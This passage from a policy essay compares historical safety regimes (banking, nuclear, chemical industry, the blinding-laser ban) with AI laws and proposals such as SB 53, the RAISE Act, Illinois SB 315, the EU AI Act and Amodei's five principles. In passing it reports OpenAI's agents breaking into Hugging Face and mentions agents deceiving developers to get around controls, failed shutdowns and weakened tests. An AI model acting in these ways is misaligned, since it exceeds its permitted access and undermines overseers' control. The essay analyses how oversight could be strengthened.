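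The GAO found that the triggers fired late because capital is a lagging measure. Bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before a bank's capital falls. For example, a bank that reports assets of 100 and capital of 6 has a core ratio of 6 per cent and counts as well capitalised on that measure. If its loans are worth 5 less than its accounts show, its true capital is 1 on assets of 95, or about 1 per cent. It belongs in the lowest category, but no trigger fires until it records the loss.

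The GAO found that other indicators, including the quality of a bank's loans and how easily it could raise cash, helped to predict failure. Regulators had the power to act on such signs before capital ran short, but they did so too inconsistently to make up reliably for the rule's late trigger. AI developers could likewise add early indicators, such as near misses during tests, to thresholds that measure only what a finished model can do.

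### Nuclear power and the cost of strictness

Nuclear power is the main cautionary example of strict rules set too early. American plants became so expensive that utilities almost stopped ordering them, and many relied on coal, whose pollution kills people every year even without an accident. If safety rules were the reason, they may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined why American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. Across 107 plants, construction costs rose by a factor of about 2.15 each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas most technologies become cheaper with practice. The researchers also looked for savings within individual designs, but the first plant built was the cheapest for three of the four most common designs and among the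 cheapest for the fourth.

For one standard design, 72 per cent of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. According to a 1988 government database, many of these costs arose from safety rules and how companies reacted to them. Designers kept changing their plans to meet new requirements, and builders had to redo finished work.

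To separate the causes of rising costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that should hold radioactive material in after an accident. From 1976 to 1987, the volume that one worker installed in an hour fell by about 50 per cent for concrete and 40 per cent for steel. At the same wage, the labour cost per cubic metre therefore rose to about twice its earlier level for concrete and 1.7 times for steel. After 1987, the main cause was a new design that cooled the reactor with less help from operators but needed a steel shell five times as thick.

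They estimate that direct interference for safety, such as inspections that interrupted work, caused about 30 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 2017. About another 30 per cent came from research and design changes, which partly served safety. Most of the rest came from worsening performance on site. In one survey, workers blamed 27 per cent of their unproductive time on missing tools and materials, which has little to do with regulation.

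Other writers blame regulation for much more. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even after adjusting for inflation. The newer estimate does not settle the dispute. If all the design changes were for safety, regulation's share would be about 60 per cent, and rules may also have indirectly hurt morale and productivity. The containment building makes up only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so its history may not represent the rest of the plant.

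On either view, much of the damage came from requirements that changed during construction. That is a reason to settle safeguards before a project starts, as an if-then commitment is meant to do. The NIH began to loosen its genetics rules within three years, while nuclear requirements mostly accumulated. Anyone who wants early rules for AI should therefore decide at the outset what evidence would justify relaxing them.

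### Two industries that inspected themselves

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn the grades in front of their peers.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, cannot close a plant. But a poor grade from INPO can raise the owner's insurance premiums, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a shutdown. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that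 its managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the years after INPO began its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

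The chemical industry also set up a programme to police itself after a disaster. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care and made its members promise to follow codes on safety and pollution. In the programme's first decade, however, members did not have to admit outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies that performed badly.

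King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than other companies, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

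King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. A company with a bad record could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change little. But the programme may have worked better against accidents, the danger that inspired it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that it cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69 per cent. Members may have needed less outside pressure to prevent explosions because an explosion is expensive for the company, while ordinary pollution mostly harms other people.

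Sanctions are probably the main reason that INPO had more influence over its members, but the industries also differed in how much their companies competed. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they could share what they knew and often pass the costs on to customers. Chemical companies had to compete, and AI developers are more like them. AI developers are also less obviously threatened by each other's failures than the electricity companies were, since OpenAI's rivals could carry on working after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

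### A weapon that countries banned in advance

Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before any army used it in war. In October 1995, countries agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The danger was real, because China had offered such a laser for sale that year and the United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes. The protocol came into force in 1998, and armies have not adopted blinding lasers since.

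The ban on blinding laser weapons was easy to accept because countries gave up little. Armies already had other ways to disable soldiers, and the protocol still allows lasers for measuring distance, guiding weapons and temporarily dazzling people. It does not cover blindness that a permitted laser causes by accident. Countries could also define the banned weapon by its purpose, which is much harder to do for a general AI model that can help both medical researchers and attackers. The case supports early bans on narrow uses that few people want, but it is weak evidence about whether countries would give up a technology they expect to make them richer or stronger.

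### Where AI differs

AI changes faster than the fields in these examples. The Asilomar rules lasted almost four years before the NIH substantially relaxed them, and a bank's capital ratio means much the same from one decade to the next. OpenAI's models went from reaching its High cyber threshold to reaching its Critical one in seven months. A fixed rule for AI will go out of date sooner, and the people revising it will have less experience to draw on.

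Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so an agreement among them would involve fewer parties than Asilomar did. But other developers, in several countries, follow within months. No single body funds them all, as the NIH funded geneticists, or licenses them all, as the nuclear regulator licensed American reactors. An agreement that covers only the leading companies may therefore delay a dangerous capability but not control it for long.

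AI companies have far more money at stake than the geneticists of 1974, who risked losing credit for a discovery. Penalties and outside checks therefore matter more for AI than they did at Asilomar.

The other large difference is that AI models, unlike reactors, can be copied by downloading them. The scientists at Asilomar were frightened because engineered bacteria copy themselves, but they could address the danger by using strains that die outside the laboratory. Developers have no proven way to make stolen or published model weights stop working on someone else's computers.

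## How a promise becomes a legal duty

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that turn some of the promises in an AI developer's safety framework into legal duties, with penalties for breaking them. Under the American laws, the developer still writes the framework.

The table compares these laws with the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 and with two proposals. One is the sponsor's 2025 draft of SB 813, a California bill. The other is the plan for federal legislation that Amodei published in November 2026.

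| Instrument | Who sets the threshold? | Who sets the safeguard? | Can the developer rewrite them? | What happens on breach? | Can anyone stop training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Fine of up to $1 million | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | Developer | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not on safety grounds |
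| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| EU AI Act and its code | Developer, for risks the code lists | Developer, subject to the Commission | Yes, but it must inform the Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
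| White House Accord | Company | Company | Yes | No legal penalty | No |
| SB 813 (2025 draft) | Private certifier | Private certifier | Not alone | Loss of the certificate | No |
| Amodei's plan | Law or regulator | Partly law or regulator | Not alone | Not yet specified | Yes, the government |

### Three state laws built on the developer's own framework

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from models used inside the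 company. If the company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

The act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A developer can disregard information that is already public, but only if people can get it from somewhere other than an AI model, so it is not enough that a rival's model gives the same answers. But the act does not forbid escape clauses, so a developer could still write one into its framework.

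Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They would not have to report most accidents of the kind seen in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did not cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Late changes to the bill limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential.

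New York first passed a stricter law, the original RAISE Act, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* dropped the ban and closely follows California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

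New York kept some differences. Developers must describe their methods "in detail" and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Although this requirement resembles a licence, the office cannot reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

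Illinois added an outside check with SB 315, which passed the senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it has complied with the act. The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then publishes the report but may redact parts of it.

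New York and Illinois could not fine anyone under these laws before January 2027, when the laws took effect. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that once the model was rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not take the dispute to court, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

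### Why a vague promise can be safer for the company

These state laws require a company to do what it has said it will do. A law could instead set the safeguard itself, for example by banning the release of any model able to guide a novice through making a weapon unless its filters have resisted a skilled team of testers for a set time. American banking law does this by setting capital thresholds that a bank cannot rewrite. For AI, the closest attempts were New York's original ban and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down.

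Enforcing a company's own framework lets each developer use methods that suit its models and change them as research improves. It also avoids asking legislators to choose safeguards they do not understand. But it can penalise the company that promised more. Suppose two developers each release, without protection, a model that gives a novice a 10 per cent chance of making a weapon. One had promised to withhold any such model, so it has clearly broken its framework. The other had promised only "appropriate safeguards" and can argue that it considered this appropriate.

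Larger fines alone would not solve this problem. If a company thinks a precise promise carries a 10 per cent chance of a fine, and the maximum fine is $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of at most $100,000. If the maximum were $300 million, the expected cost could reach $30 million, and the company's lawyers would have a much stronger reason to remove the promise. Lawmakers who want higher fines therefore also need to specify what every framework must contain at a minimum.

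Current fines are small for these companies. A developer that earns $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than an hour. A fine of that size would hardly deter it from releasing a valuable model, although a lawsuit could also bring bad publicity and force it to hand over documents.

The laws put some limits on vagueness. A company cannot leave out any of the ten subjects or make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it can rely on the new version immediately, so it could weaken a safeguard and release a model weeks before explaining the change.

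The same law can also lead a company to keep two frameworks. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and use another "for real". He expects companies that care less about safety to find a required risk report even easier to game.

Anthropic gave a more favourable account when it published the compliance framework in December 2025. It said the framework would cover its legal duties, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it thought best practice should be, including where that went beyond the law. This is a reasonable way to keep ambitious goals without risking a fine for each one it misses. It also lets Anthropic choose which of its promises the state is most likely to enforce. In February 2026,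 Anthropic removed its promise to pause from the voluntary document.

The Responsible Scaling Policy may not be entirely separate from the compliance framework. SB 53 broadly defines a framework as documented procedures for managing catastrophic risk, so a court might decide that the policy counts as one too. The ban on misleading statements also covers statements in any company document. But even if the promise to pause had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it there too by publishing a justification.

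### Stronger powers in Europe

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify the tests or safeguards. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only its safety chapter.

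Under the safety chapter, developers must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. They set the level of risk they will accept for each, define tiers to measure it and choose the safeguards. They also commit to continuing a model's development, release or use only if its risks are acceptable. The code therefore includes a promise to stop when the safeguards are inadequate, which the three state laws leave to the company.

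A developer could still set a lenient limit or interpret its results generously. But it must give its framework and its report on each model to the Commission, which can demand information, evaluate a model itself and ask for better safeguards. If necessary, the Commission can restrict the model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. It has no equally explicit power to halt a training run, so its strongest measure comes late if the danger arises inside the company.

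The Commission has also been able to fine developers since August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who checks the company

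An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company complied with the law, which includes checking whether it followed its own framework. The auditor can therefore report full compliance even if the framework is weak. To judge whether the framework is good enough, the auditor needs an outside standard, and few exist for frontier AI.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body to write shared standards. All three state laws would give the body's work some legal relevance, because they require a developer to describe how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. A shared standard would make vague frameworks easier to criticise. But if the largest developers control the body, they may choose measures they already have. The laws also do not oblige a company to adopt every standard it describes.

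Two California bills introduced in 2025 take a different approach. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models against their own safety standards. Developers would have had a reason to seek certification because it would have given them a defence against some lawsuits. But if a certifier was too lenient, people harmed by a model it should not have certified would have found it harder to win compensation. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on independence and conduct.

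The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also relies on outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. Its main advantage over a company's private promise is that the six companies made it together, in public, to a president who can put pressure on them. But a company could withdraw without breaking any law, and a president who opposes binding rules may not object.

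Amodei notes that the Accord recommends steps similar to embedding evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. An embedded evaluator could notice a failed shutdown or a weakened test within days, while an annual auditor mostly examines a company's past actions. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

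Mowshowitz objects that evaluators still have less access than employees. The Illinois law suggests a compromise in which the auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, but the company can require the auditor to read documents on site, limit note-taking and impose confidentiality. These conditions protect secrets without letting the company decide which evidence to withhold, but strict limits on notes could make it hard for an auditor to prove what it found.

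The Illinois rule on payment would not stop an evaluator from being lenient to keep a client. Paying evaluators from a public fund, financed by a levy on developers, would reduce this pressure. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so the same method could fund evaluators.

### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would give the government the power the American states lack. His five principles, as Stanton and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) report them, are:

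1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as when they released one. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
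3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

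The fifth principle is an if-then commitment with an outside enforcer, and it is close to the promise Anthropic removed from its own policy nine months earlier. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic is willing to stop only when its rivals must stop too. A law would require that of its American rivals. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution.

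Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process when it blocks a model, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would instead have the government go to court to halt a model's development, internal use or public use if its other measures failed to prevent a serious threat. Courts protect companies better from officials who dislike them, but they are slower. During OpenAI's accident on 20 September, a research run continued for more than two hours after the alarm. Neither an agency nor a court could have acted in time, so the company itself has to carry out the immediate shutdown. A government order is better suited to controlling whether the work resumes.

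Without a law giving it a clear blocking power, the government might still intervene. A commentary by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, criticises the use of older, possibly unlawful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give the affected company no due process. Even people who expect the government to rarely need a clear blocking power therefore have a reason to support one.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports several criticisms of the plan. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Simple arithmetic partly supports him. If a company finished a more capable model every six months, each model could still spend about half that time improving its successor after a 90-day wait. But according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, Amodei would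 let an authority extend the wait substantially, so the effect would depend on how willing the authority was to extend it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. Reviewing models one by one could then give companies official approval to continue dangerous work. The objection is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, which depend on tests or thresholds. It weakens the case for the waiting period less, because a regulator could require a wait for every model clearly more capable than the last without proving that any was dangerous.

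Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He points out that the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft in October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Bullock says Anthropic describes its support for the draft as a mistake, but he does not find that plausible. He proposes writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

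The word "imminent" matters to the argument for committing early because a power that begins only when catastrophe is close would come too late to get a safeguard built if it takes a year to build. A narrow power does, however, protect companies from officials who would block models because of remote fears. According to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, would reserve its emergency authority and the standard for its auditors for catastrophic risk, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A threshold based on the size of the possible harm is easier to defend than one based on how soon it will happen.

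In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The bill would not rely on a company to report its own results, but someone would still have to define what counts as surpassing people and detect when a model had done so.

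### The dispute over state laws

The Trump administration opposes binding rules on AI developers, including state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the state laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, however, and Illinois passed its act despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as strong opposition from the administration.

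Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. Supporters of preemption argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. This is a fair concern, but the three existing state laws largely share the same definitions and duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they amount to a de facto national standard. The remaining differences are manageable for a company with revenue above $500 million. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company can meet the 72-hour deadline in both states.

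The stronger objection to preemption is that Congress might remove the state laws and put little in their place. In 2025, Republicans tried to block state rules without passing any federal ones, and the Senate rejected this 99 to 1. Later proposals offer something in return for preemption. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan, and they produced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a comprehensive bill on frontier AI safety. LawAI reports that news of Mythos's cyber abilities helped persuade her.

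Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, leaving states free to pass stricter rules in most areas. He differs from the 2025 draft of SB 813 in wanting companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he would let Congress override state rules on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. Federal minimums make sense while lawmakers are still learning which safeguards work, since one state can try a stricter requirement before others copy it. But they give developers less certainty, because developers may have to change how they comply each time a state goes further.

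### The new Congress

Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. Wiblin thinks this is achievable, since several Republican senators already want rules on AI.

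A presidential veto is a much larger obstacle. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted for it, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything Congress passed and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override it was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thinks Republicans have seen what their inaction led to.

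Congress could still pass narrower measures. Wiblin expects broad support for export controls and sees signs of support for whistleblower protections, incident reporting and mandatory shutdown systems. Members could attach funding for CAISI, the federal body he thinks would probably handle AI regulation, to a budget or defence bill that the president would find hard to veto. They could also question company staff under oath about accidents and unpublished safety tests, which would produce evidence without a new law.

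One measure he considers popular in both parties would go further than any of the state laws. Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they fix the weaknesses that let foreign governments steal model weights. The law itself would set both the safeguard and the fallback, and a company could not rewrite either. The strictest security takes years to build, so legislators would have to choose between a level that companies could reach soon and one that might stop training for a long time.

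Wiblin doubts these measures will be enough and expects that only another shocking accident would win over Trump or two-thirds of Congress. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. He predicts that after such an accident, many more politicians would take part, most of them would know less about AI, and the public might want to punish the companies as much as restrain them.
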